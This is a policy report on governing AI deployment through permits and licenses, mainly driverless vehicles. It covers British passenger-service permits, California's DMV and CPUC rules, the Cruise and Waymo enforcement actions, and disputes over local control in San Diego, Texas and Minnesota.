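# Governing AI Deployment Through Existing Permits and Licenses

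## What is a permit, and how can its conditions govern an AI system?

A permit is official permission to do something that the law otherwise prohibits, usually for a stated activity, place or period. Governments have long used permits to control taxis, medical practice, construction and the filling of wetlands. Many AI systems now fall under these older permit systems because of the work they do or where they do it. A driverless taxi is a vehicle for hire, software that renews prescriptions does part of a doctor's job, and a data center is a large building that uses a lot of electricity. In each case a public body must first give permission, and it can attach permit conditions, which are requirements that the holder must meet to obtain or keep the permit.

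A license, in the sense used here, is a permit that a person or firm holds to practice an occupation or run a kind of business. American federal law instead treats a permit as one type of "license", alongside certificates, registrations and charters. The label matters little. *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from ACUS, which advises US agencies on procedure, applies one definition of a permit regardless of what an agency calls the document.

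*The Permit Power Revisited*, by the American law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016), defines a permit by six elements. A statute must give the power to issue it, explicitly or implicitly; an administrative agency must exercise that power; the agency must have some discretion; a court must be able to review the decision; the agency must actually grant permission; and the statute must otherwise forbid the act. Permits therefore fall between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. An agency can demand information from a permit holder and add performance conditions, but it cannot single out an exempt project and bring it back under supervision. A legislature that exempts an AI product altogether therefore gives up this means of supervising it.

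### Statute, regulation, permit, condition

Britain's rules for driverless passenger services have three layers. The top layer is the enabling statute, the law that gives an agency its power to issue permits and limits that power. Here it is the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, under which a national authority may grant permits for carrying passengers in automated vehicles. The second layer is the regulations that ministers make under the Act. *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* limit a permit to five years and list the grounds for taking it away. The third layer is the permit itself, which is issued to one operator and must name the areas, the vehicles, the period and the conditions.

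Under the Act, a permit condition can either limit the service, for instance to certain streets, or impose a duty on the holder. Breaching a duty can lead to civil sanctions as well as loss of the permit. Parliament also required every permit to oblige its holder to publish reports on how it protects passengers and serves older and disabled people.

Each layer of rules is easier to change than the one above it. Parliament has to pass an amendment to change the Act, and a minister has to consult before making new regulations, but an agency can vary one operator's permit after giving notice and hearing objections.

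The British ban is indirect, because it comes from taxi, private hire and bus law, which forbids unlicensed passenger services. The new permit exempts the vehicles it names from that law in the areas it names. An operator may still apply for the old licenses instead, but the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), warns that this could be "difficult and cumbersome". The government expects the permit to become compulsory in effect once the whole Act is in force, which it plans for the second half of 2027. California's ban is more direct. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), no vehicle may drive itself on a public road except as the state's statute and rules allow.

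### The life of a permit on one shuttle route

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless eight-seat shuttle between the railway station and the hospital in an English town where a local authority controls the bus network under a franchising scheme. The company and the town are invented, but the British rules used in this example have been in force since May 15, 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *Expert comment Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026).

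The company applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which acts for the Secretary of State for Transport. According to DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, the application includes an operational plan, a deployment safety plan, an incident management plan, proof of finances, and accounts of how the company will handle data, safeguarding and accessibility. DVSA reads the documents, visits the operation and inspects the shuttles before they enter service.

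The Vehicle Certification Agency, not DVSA, assesses whether the shuttle can drive itself. It can limit its approval to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself. Some regulators also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California's motor vehicle department requires a description of one that covers "artificial intelligence safety" and cybersecurity as well as mechanical safety.

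Meanwhile DVSA consults the emergency services and traffic authorities that the shuttle would substantially affect, and asks the franchising authority for its consent. If the authority does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. If it refuses with written reasons, the application ends, and the Act provides no specific appeal. The authority can only accept or reject the service as submitted, so any negotiation about the route has to happen beforehand.

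If the agency agrees, the permit might confine the shuttle to one route between six in the morning and ten at night, forbid running in snow, require remote staff whom passengers can reach, and oblige the company to report every collision and every shuttle that blocks traffic. Reporting conditions may extend to other businesses, such as insurers, and the Secretary of State may publish facts about safety incidents when that serves the public interest. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) sets the first permits at roughly 12 to 18 months, though the legal maximum is five years. A company with a 12-month permit can apply for renewal only between its sixth and tenth months, so the agency will judge the service on perhaps half a year of operation.

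After four months the company wants to add a stop at a college. This requires an amendment to the permit, called a "variation". Because the original permit needed the franchising authority's consent, the variation does too, with the same six-week time limit.

Then, in thick fog, a shuttle stops across the hospital entrance and holds up an ambulance. The listed grounds for varying, suspending or withdrawing a permit include unacceptable delay to an emergency worker, serious safety concerns and repeated traffic infractions. Before deciding, DVSA must normally write to the company and the franchising authority with its reasons and consider their replies. In an urgent case, it can suspend the permit before hearing from them. It can also choose a milder measure, such as a temporary ban on running in fog.

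When the government consulted on the urgent power, 102 of the 125 respondents to the question were in favor. One technology developer, however, warned that an immediate restriction could threaten a company's existence, and asked for a definition of "urgent" and a right to go to court. A local authority worried that it might consider a case urgent when the Secretary of State did not, and that it would have no power to stop the service itself. The Department for Transport kept the power as proposed, and the regulations let the Secretary of State judge whether a case is urgent.

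Withdrawal, the British term for revocation, rests on the same grounds. Two of them make the application enforceable. The first is a false statement of material fact, even if the applicant believed it. The second is a material "statement of expectation" that has not come true. For example, if the company forecast that its staff would free a stuck shuttle within five minutes and they regularly take twenty, DVSA can act on that ground alone.

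The company has 28 days to ask for an internal review. In California, where a permit has no expiry date, the hearing is also internal. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the director or a department officer conducts the hearing, and requesting one does not lift an immediate suspension.

### Specific and general permits

The shuttle company has what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, which an agency writes for one applicant after studying its case. The activity is forbidden until the agency approves it. An agency writes a general permit in advance for a class of activity, and anyone who meets its terms may carry out that activity until the agency withdraws approval.

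The type of permit also affects when the agency does its work. With a general permit, the agency does most of it at the start, when it has to make findings about a whole category of activity. With specific permits, it does the work as each application arrives. *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, gives an example of each extreme: standing permits from the US Army Corps of Engineers that let people fill some wetlands without filing any paperwork, and the long approval process for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Many permits fall in between. Under some, the holder sends a notice and may start unless the agency objects.

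Biber and Ruhl's default rule depends on the risk of harm and how much that harm varies from case to case. The agency should issue a general permit when both are low, review each case when both are high, and use something intermediate in mixed cases. The shuttle belongs near the case-by-case end, because it can kill someone and a hospital entrance poses different problems from a campus road. A general permit might suit software that drafts appointment letters for a clinic.

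AI fits this scheme a little awkwardly. A thousand vehicles running the same software vary less than a thousand human drivers, which seems to favor a general permit, but a flaw in that software is present in every vehicle at once. ACUS asks agencies to weigh cumulative effects as well as individual ones. Under that test, identical copies are a reason to scrutinize the shared system more closely, even if the agency then spends less time on each vehicle.

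### What permits do besides saying yes or no

Biber and Ruhl (2014) wrote in response to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had called permitting a "racket". They accepted that agencies can abuse their permitting power and described seven things that permits do, some of them benefits and some drawbacks. This report adds the AI examples below to illustrate their list.

| Function | What it would mean for AI |
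|---|---|
| Barrier to entry | A large developer can absorb test costs and paperwork that would stop a small one. |
| Source of information | The agency learns from many operators where systems run and how they fail. |
| Tailoring to circumstances | The hospital shuttle gets terms about ambulances that a campus shuttle may not need. |
| Political tool | A short notice may be acceptable to users of a popular product who would fight a full review. |
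| Enforcement tool | Inspectors have a named operator and written limits to compare with the system's logs. |
| Constraint on officials | Public comment and court review make it harder to favor one developer over another. |
| Saving of work | One agency's assessment of a system can serve other permits that depend on it. |

Britain already relies on the last of these, since DVSA does not repeat the Vehicle Certification Agency's work. Biber and Ruhl warn that the political function carries a risk, because pressure for a lighter permit can lower the standard. They advise agencies not to choose a general permit on political grounds alone.

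The barrier to entry is the most disputed item. Biber and Ruhl see some merit in burdensome paperwork, because it can screen out harmful activities that bring little benefit. A reviewer at the legal journal Jotwell objected that the cost should reflect the harm an activity does to others, and that a tax would collect the money that paperwork wastes. The objection seems right for AI, because a rich company can afford almost any application, and its willingness to pay is poor evidence of how its system will behave.

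### Where a permit can take hold

A public body can govern AI most directly by setting permit conditions for the system and its operator. A state motor vehicle department decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and a city may do the same for delivery robots on its sidewalks. Several bodies can regulate the same machine. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that California's utilities commission has separate requirements for companies that run robotaxis.

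In medicine, therapy and law, regulators usually have authority over the human professional. State licensing boards, and for lawyers the courts and bar authorities, control who may practice, and the law defines a scope of practice, the acts that a licensed professional may perform. A board may have no authority over the company that trained a chatbot, but it can discipline a therapist who hands patients over to one. Many scholars see occupational licensing as a way for incumbents to keep out competitors. Blevins (2019), in *License to Uber*, goes further and argues that many newer state and local licensing requirements are illegal. If a board of practitioners writes conditions on AI, it could also be suspected of protecting incumbents.

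An insurance company also needs a license, and in this case the state insurance department deals with the regulated firm. Its examiners can ask how the insurer treats its customers, regardless of whether a clerk or a model makes the decisions.

The remaining point of control is the data center and its power supply. A data center may need a conditional use permit from a zoning board or city council, permission for a land use that zoning allows only case by case. The state utility commission approves the large-load tariff, which sets the rates and terms on which a utility serves very large customers. A tariff is rather like a general permit because its terms exist before any particular customer asks for power.

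### Which conditions bear on alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its users, its overseers and the public intend. Researchers often use the word for the goals a model acquires in training, but permits mostly govern how systems behave in use. Five kinds of permit condition affect that behavior.

The simplest conditions limit where a system may act. They cap the damage even when nobody understands why the system went wrong, provided that something other than the system's own judgment enforces them. Proof before use, such as test miles or a safety case, is more informative but can become outdated. In California, a company needs new approval to add an area, road type or vehicle model, but the list of changes that need approval does not include a new version of the driving software. Under the British regulations, such an update might count as a "material change" in the circumstances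 behind the permit, if DVSA chose to interpret them that way.

A human fallback works only if the person who can step in acts quickly and understands the situation, so California's new rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The agency can learn from incident reports what testing missed, though this depends heavily on the company noticing its own failures and describing them honestly. The power to halt the system makes the other conditions enforceable. It can also be unusually effective when systems share software, because one order can stop every copy that has the fault.

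Other conditions concern only cost, noise or land: application fees, the distance between a data center and its neighbors, the sound of its backup generators, and who pays for a new power line. These may be worthwhile, but they apply in the same way whether the models inside the data center behave well or badly. The same permit can contain both kinds of condition, and the balance between them can change. During the British pilot, the shuttle company's permit requires it to update software and respond to problems on the road. *Automated passenger service permits* expects that once the full Act applies, permit terms will focus on matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, while separately authorized companies will be responsible for how the vehicle drives.

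## How does California use permits to control driverless cars?

A company that wants to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses charter services such as limousines, decides whether the company may charge for rides.

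The legislature first allowed self-driving cars on public roads in 2012, for testing with a driver on board. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014 and its first rules for cars without a driver in 2018. By June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit to test without a driver.

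### What each agency examines

The DMV assesses whether the cars drive safely. A manufacturer must specify the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves (the "operational design domain"), certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions, and satisfy the DMV that they do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington points out that the rules never define that phrase, which leaves the DMV wide discretion over who gets a permit.

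The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires a company that wants to charge for driverless rides to hold the DMV permit, carry insurance and write a passenger safety plan, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The plan must cover problems that a human driver would ordinarily handle, such as a hostile person approaching the car or a blind passenger trying to find it. If strangers will share a car, the plan must also address assault and harassment.

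The commissioners themselves decide a company's first application. Staff review later changes to the plan, checking only whether the revised version meets requirements the Commission has already set.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed approval from both agencies for its latest expansion. The DMV gave its approval on November 21, 2025. Until then, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. The approval covered more of both regions and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo still could not sell rides in the new areas because the CPUC first had to approve a revised safety plan, which the company submitted on January 28, 2026.

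San Diego's transit agency protested, fearing that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trolley tracks. It cited a power cut in San Francisco the month before, when Waymo cars had stopped in the streets. It also argued that the service would hurt taxi drivers and that cities should have a say. Its taxicab committee filed a second protest, about jobs. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support of Waymo, including groups for blind people, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

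The CPUC's staff rejected both protests. They wrote that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility, and that the other complaints either reopened questions the Commission had settled or belonged in its separate proceeding on robotaxi policy. But on May 1 the staff asked Waymo for more detail on two risks, children riding alone and riders' safety during "operational disruptions". The second overlaps with the transit agency's complaint. Waymo replied on May 15, and the staff approved the plan on August 14, 2026.

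Under the staff's answer, a transit agency worried about blocked tracks would take its concern to the DMV. In the DMV's process, the company's only formal duty to local authorities before it starts service is to tell them in writing where and when its cars will run.

### The Cruise suspension of 2023

Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. This left the department with an awkward choice about Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

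In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial driverless service around the clock. Within days its cars were blocking emergency responders and freezing at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut down the whole service and could not order a lesser restriction, so it asked Cruise to take half its fleet off the road, and Cruise agreed.

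On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the victim 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly paper, Cruise was accused of misrepresenting the crash to the DMV by pausing the video before the dragging began. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. The Assembly paper calls this both a revocation and a suspension. It was formally a suspension, but Cruise never got either permit back.

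Cruise also paid for its incomplete accounts of the crash. It settled with the CPUC for $112,500, paid $1.5 million under a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and confirmed in February 2025 that the service would not return. The suspension was probably not the only reason, but without those permits Cruise could not charge for driverless rides or test driverless cars in California.

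By June 2026 the DMV had taken action against only one other company, Pony.ai. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving software in one of its test cars, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a sign. The DMV quickly took away the company's permit. The crash also led to a federal recall of three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted that Pony.ai had already corrected the code. But the company did not get permission to drive again until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver. That was a heavy penalty for a fault the company had fixed immediately, which may explain why the DMV used this power so rarely.

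### Three stages and a safety case

The DMV published a first draft of new rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026. Under these rules, a company must pass through three stages in order: testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and commercial deployment. The old rules did not require a company to move through the stages gradually. The new rules also set a minimum number of test miles, which depends on the kind of vehicle.

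| Vehicle | Miles at each testing stage | Further miles before a major change to a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (under 25 miles per hour) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy (over 10,000 pounds) | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A light robotaxi needs 100,000 miles of driving before it can carry paying passengers without a driver. A driverless truck needs a million, though up to 400,000 of its miles at each stage may come from outside California. Adding a new area, extending the hours of service, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour each count as a major change. The application fee is $3,275, which is small compared with the cost of the driving.

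These minimums help keep out companies that have barely tested their cars, but they are much less useful for finding rare failures. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and 50,000 miles is less than 0.1% of that. A new entrant could easily complete its test miles without encountering a freeway lane that a road crew has just closed.

The safety case is meant to fill this gap. It must address 14 subjects, by Covington's count. For nearly a decade, NHTSA had only encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, and they tended to submit general descriptions of their products. California now requires a safety case and intends to judge its substance. Companies objected that the DMV was asking for more than a safety case includes under the industry's own standards, and that outside experts would see confidential material. The DMV kept the requirement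 and answered that contracts would protect the companies' secrets.

The California DMV's deployment rules require the company to submit only a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, supported by a description of the evidence. The company signs under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can ask for more. But an official can do little to check a simulation by reading a summary of it, and the rules allow the department to consult outside experts but don't require it to.

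### Emergencies and traffic violations

Other parts of the 2026 rules carry out AB 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The statute requires a robotaxi company to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to fit certain vehicles with a two-way voice link. A remote employee must be able to immobilize the car. Police officers and firefighters must be able to move it themselves or have the company move it as they direct. Emergency officials may order a company's cars to avoid an area, and police may issue notices when a car breaks traffic law.

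The DMV's rules set numerical limits for some of these duties. The 30-second limit on answering emergency calls has applied since July 1, 2026, and whoever answers must know what is happening around the vehicle. San Francisco's blackout of December 20, 2025 shows why the city wanted a deadline. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. Faster answering would have solved only part of the problem, because the company also needs enough people to get that many stopped cars moving.

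When an emergency official marks out an area to avoid, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away, but the rules set no deadline for cars already inside to get out. According to the California DMV's announcement, those cars must exit, and a company whose cars don't comply may face a restriction or suspension.

Traffic violations are harder to handle because a driverless car has no driver for the police to ticket. Officers can now write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The notice carries no fine. The California State Assembly paper contrasts this with human drivers, who pay for each ticket and can eventually lose their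 licenses. According to the paper, it is also unclear what the DMV will do with the notices. They may be most useful as a record. A department can use them to show a pattern of bad driving, and each one entitles it to demand the car's video and sensor data.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The 2026 rules also let the DMV impose smaller restrictions, which it could not do in the Cruise case. It can now reduce the number of cars in an area, lower speeds, shorten hours, require a person in the vehicle, or exclude certain places, types of road or weather. The Assembly paper notes that these restrictions resemble those Cruise had agreed to voluntarily.

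The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, as an immediate suspension would. To have it lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

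The rules may not last in their present form, because the Teamsters union has promised to sue and Covington reports that state and federal politicians want to overturn them. But the DMV used its new powers against the state's largest robotaxi company within seven months.

### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company halted freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report. The report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), and the remedy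 was new software that improved how the cars recognized work zones and chose their routes.

Waymo's freeway rides started to return on July 29 (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The CPUC's staff approved Waymo's expansion 16 days later. Of the two agencies, the DMV is responsible for how the cars handle roadworks, so a fault in that area gave the CPUC's staff no reason to refuse.

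The new software did not fix the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol vehicles hold back the cars behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

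On November 11 the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. The order barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California but did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. Waymo could still test on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car, the company's term as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In effect, the restriction returned Waymo's freeway driving to the first of the three stages.

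The public learned of the restriction on November 17, when the DMV announced it by email. For the six days before that, a passenger in another state had no way of knowing that California considered Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. The deployment rules do not require the department to publish a restriction. They require the manufacturer to inform the owners of the affected vehicles. That makes sense for cars that people have bought, but when a robotaxi company owns its fleet, the rule does not require it to tell passengers.

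That phrase also indicates which rule the DMV relied on, although its public statement, as quoted in the news, cites no section. Two provisions in the DMV's deployment rules allow an immediate restriction for an "imminent hazard". One oddly refers to a manufacturer's "testing", so the other, which explicitly covers deployment, is the safer basis for an order against a commercial service. The testing rules give the DMV a similar power.

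By November 17 Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in the last three. Waymo presented the wider pause as its own decision, taken to "evaluate our performance", and it can presumably end that part without asking California. Still, the halt in Arizona, Florida and Texas came just after a state permit order that covered only California's freeways. It is hard for a company that runs similar software everywhere to defend its freeway driving in other states when a regulator has just called it dangerous in Burlingame.

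In its reply, Waymo stressed that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was still providing over half a million trips a week on surface streets. It has also claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury. These crash figures are impressive and matter to whether robotaxis should exist at all, but they have little bearing on this order. They are averages over all the miles Waymo's cars have driven without a human at the wheel, while its public freeway service was only a year old and had been suspended for about two months of that year. Crash rates also don't count incidents in which a car drives through a work zone without hitting anybody.

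To return to the freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). As of November 18, the restriction was in force and the DMV had given no date for a decision. In its published reply, Waymo mentioned working with the department but not asking for a hearing.

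### What a partial restriction can and cannot do

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits within a week of two incidents that, on the available accounts, hurt nobody. In August 2023, it had responded to blocked emergency vehicles and a collision with a fire truck by negotiating. Two cases cannot prove that the new powers caused this change. Waymo had already had one chance to fix its construction-zone problem, and the DMV had reason to be less patient after its experience with Cruise. But it seems very unlikely that the department would have stopped more than a million passenger trips a month in California because three cars had entered a closed lane. A narrower order is easier to justify, so the DMV can issue it sooner and with less evidence of harm.

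The Waymo order was also better suited to the problem than the Cruise agreement had been. Halving Cruise's fleet presumably reduced the number of obstructed streets, but each remaining car was as likely to freeze as before. The freeway ban kept Waymo's cars off the roads where they had repeatedly gone wrong and where high speeds put road workers in the most danger.

An order limited to freeways assumes that the fault is confined to freeways. City streets have roadworks too, and a car that responds wrongly to police vehicles on Interstate 280 might do the same elsewhere. The DMV seems to have partly recognized this, because it wants evidence on emergency vehicles and other road situations as well as construction zones. Meanwhile, Waymo's cars still encounter roadworks and police vehicles on city streets. If similar incidents occur there, the case for limiting the order to freeways will look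 much weaker.

Penalties also affect a company's incentives. A partial restriction lets the company keep most of its income, which reduces the pressure to fix the fault quickly. But a company that could lose its whole business over a bad crash has a strong reason to play the crash down. The 2026 rules handle this fairly sensibly, since a company that admits a fault may face only a limit on one type of road, while misrepresenting safety information remains grounds for immediate suspension.

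Full suspension is still the right response when the agency cannot tell how far a fault extends or can no longer believe the company's account of it. Both were arguably true of Cruise in October 2023.

### Where the DMV gets its information

The DMV was able to suspend Cruise only because it found out something the company had not shown it. According to the California State Assembly paper, the department learned about the less serious problem of stalled robotaxis only from social media and news reports, because the old rules did not require companies to report stalls.

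Companies must now report every quarter on vehicles that become stuck in traffic, including how long each was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on rail tracks. Companies with commercial permits must also send the DMV their crash reports, even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement. In exchange, the DMV stopped requiring "disengagement" reports, which companies filed when a test car's self-driving mode had to switch off.

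Waymo's November incidents show a gap in this list. Commercial permit holders routinely report collisions, immobilized vehicles, system failures and miles driven. A car that drives into a closed lane and back out without hitting anything may not fit any of the first three categories. The recorder required in each car does not help much either, because it has to preserve the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and these incidents did not involve one.

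Highway patrol officers and a motorist with a camera witnessed the Interstate 280 incident, but other incidents will not always have such witnesses. If an officer stops a robotaxi and writes a notice of noncompliance, the company normally forwards a copy to the DMV. If the officer writes the notice without stopping the car, the officer sends a copy directly to the DMV, which is a better arrangement. A company that withheld a notice would risk the officer mentioning it to the DMV later, but the California State Assembly paper finds no clear way for police to confirm that the DMV received a notice.

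The DMV can fill some of these gaps by asking companies for information. It may send a company a "preliminary information notice" about any suspicious incident, including one it has seen on a public website, and demand video, the software version and a list of every similar event. Ignoring the notice is itself a reason for suspension. This is a considerable improvement on 2023, but it still relies on someone outside the company noticing the first incident and on the company searching its own records honestly for the rest.

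The DMV depends on Waymo in the same way when deciding whether to let it back onto the freeways. After the incidents in May, Waymo changed its software, announced improvements and resumed service, and the incursions began again within about 14 weeks. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed the May incidents, but the spokesperson did not specify who had restricted what. Waymo may well have believed that its fix worked. The DMV will now judge another fix, again under rules that call for data from the company but do not require an independent test. The DMV could still insist on one before accepting the fix, for instance by watching the cars approach a staged lane closure and a patrol car on a closed road.

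## What can a city require of robots and driverless cars on its streets?

San Diego's transit agency lost its protest against Waymo because California leaves decisions about robotaxis to two state agencies. Another city's chances would depend mostly on its state. American cities have only the powers that state law gives them, and a state can usually take those powers back by statute. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's rules.

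Four city powers are relevant to robots and driverless cars. A city manages its streets and sidewalks, so it can close a road for a marathon or decide who may put equipment on the pavement. It may license taxis and require a business license from firms that operate within its limits. A city that owns an airport can also decide which commercial vehicles pick up passengers there.

A city's power over robotaxis at its airport is unusually secure because the city acts partly as a landowner. In September 2025, San Francisco's airport gave Waymo a permit that required the company to start with a specialist at the wheel, then offer rides to employees, and then to the public. The city could require these stages at its airport even though it has no permit of its own for robotaxis on its streets.

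Taxi licensing has proved much weaker. When Uber and Lyft arrived in the 2010s, many states moved app-based rides out of city taxi rules and into state law. Austin, Texas, insisted on fingerprint checks for drivers, and both companies left in 2016. They returned in 2017, after the Texas legislature took over the regulation of ride-hailing from cities. Robotaxis came later, and in many places the city's taxi license no longer covers the kind of ride they offer.

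### San Diego asks for a say

In January 2026 the board of San Diego's transit agency decided to protest to both California regulators. According to the Times of San Diego (2026), it also urged the legislature and the governor to restore local control, including a right for communities to vote on whether driverless vehicles may operate. The board also wanted to keep the cars from serving San Diego International Airport, but a separate regional authority runs the airport, so the board could only make a request, as it had with the state.

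The state went ahead and gave Waymo final approval by late August, Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*. On September 14, the San Diego City Council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars can operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution is a request and places no duty on Waymo or anyone else. By mid-November, local transportation officials had renewed the call after the state's freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

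The freeway ban complicates their case, because no city could have taken Waymo off every freeway in California, and the state did it within a week. But local agencies know places like trolley stations better than the DMV does, and the transit agency had raised concerns about blocked trolley tracks months before the service opened.

Los Angeles took the same route a year earlier. In a September 2025 report, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025), the head of the city's transportation department asked the council to support state and federal bills that put local control first. Los Angeles has since considered a more modest bill, SB 1246, which would give cities money and information but no veto. According to an April resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026), a company would owe the local government up to $10,000 for each vehicle that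 obstructed an emergency operation. Each violation of the bill's staffing and response rules would cost $5,000, and a company could lose its permit after three violations. Companies would also publish monthly reports on stoppages and response times, whereas the DMV now collects reports on stuck vehicles quarterly.

SB 1246 also addresses driverless cars that block streets. California law did not require a company to send anyone to the scene when this happened, so firefighters could be left to deal with the car themselves, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). Conklin is a lobbyist for California's cities. The bill was still awaiting a vote on the Assembly floor on August 19.

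### Texas and the argument over uniform rules

Texas goes further than California. A 2017 statute, SB 2205, bars cities and other local governments from imposing a franchise or any other regulation on the operation of automated vehicles. A 2025 law added a state authorization for commercial driverless service but did not let cities issue their own permits. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization.

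Austin's school district ran into this limit in fall 2025. Cameras on its buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times in the first months of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo declined, and the district had no permit it could suspend. Waymo issued a recall that December, after the federal vehicle safety regulator began investigating.

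Minnesota's legislature considered a similar ban on local rules, HF 3513, in 2026 and received testimony on both sides. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supported the bill. Its *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* (2026) argued that a statewide policy based on "nondiscrimination" still leaves cities and airports their traditional authority over roads and traffic. Under that principle, a city could close a street to all cars but not to driverless cars alone.

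A single rule across cities has good practical reasons behind it. Minneapolis and St. Paul share a border, so a robotaxi that was legal without a human monitor in one but needed one in the other would have to pick up the monitor before crossing. Few cities employ anyone who could judge a safety case. Taxi drivers may also put heavy pressure on a council, which can easily present a rule that protects their income as a safety rule.

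The City of Minneapolis opposed the part of the bill that would have barred all municipal regulation. Huser (2026), the city's representative at the legislature, wrote that driverless ride services resemble taxis and ride-hailing companies and need a similar level of local authority. The city considers local licensing and fees to be tools for keeping the public right of way safe.

The nondiscrimination principle has a more serious weakness than the letter mentions. It assumes that rules suited to human drivers will also suit driverless cars, but the two fail in different ways. A driverless car that strays toward a fire may not respond to a shout the way a person can. One fault in shared software can make a whole fleet pass stopped school buses, and when traffic lights went out in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. A city limited to neutral rules cannot address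 these problems without restricting everyone.

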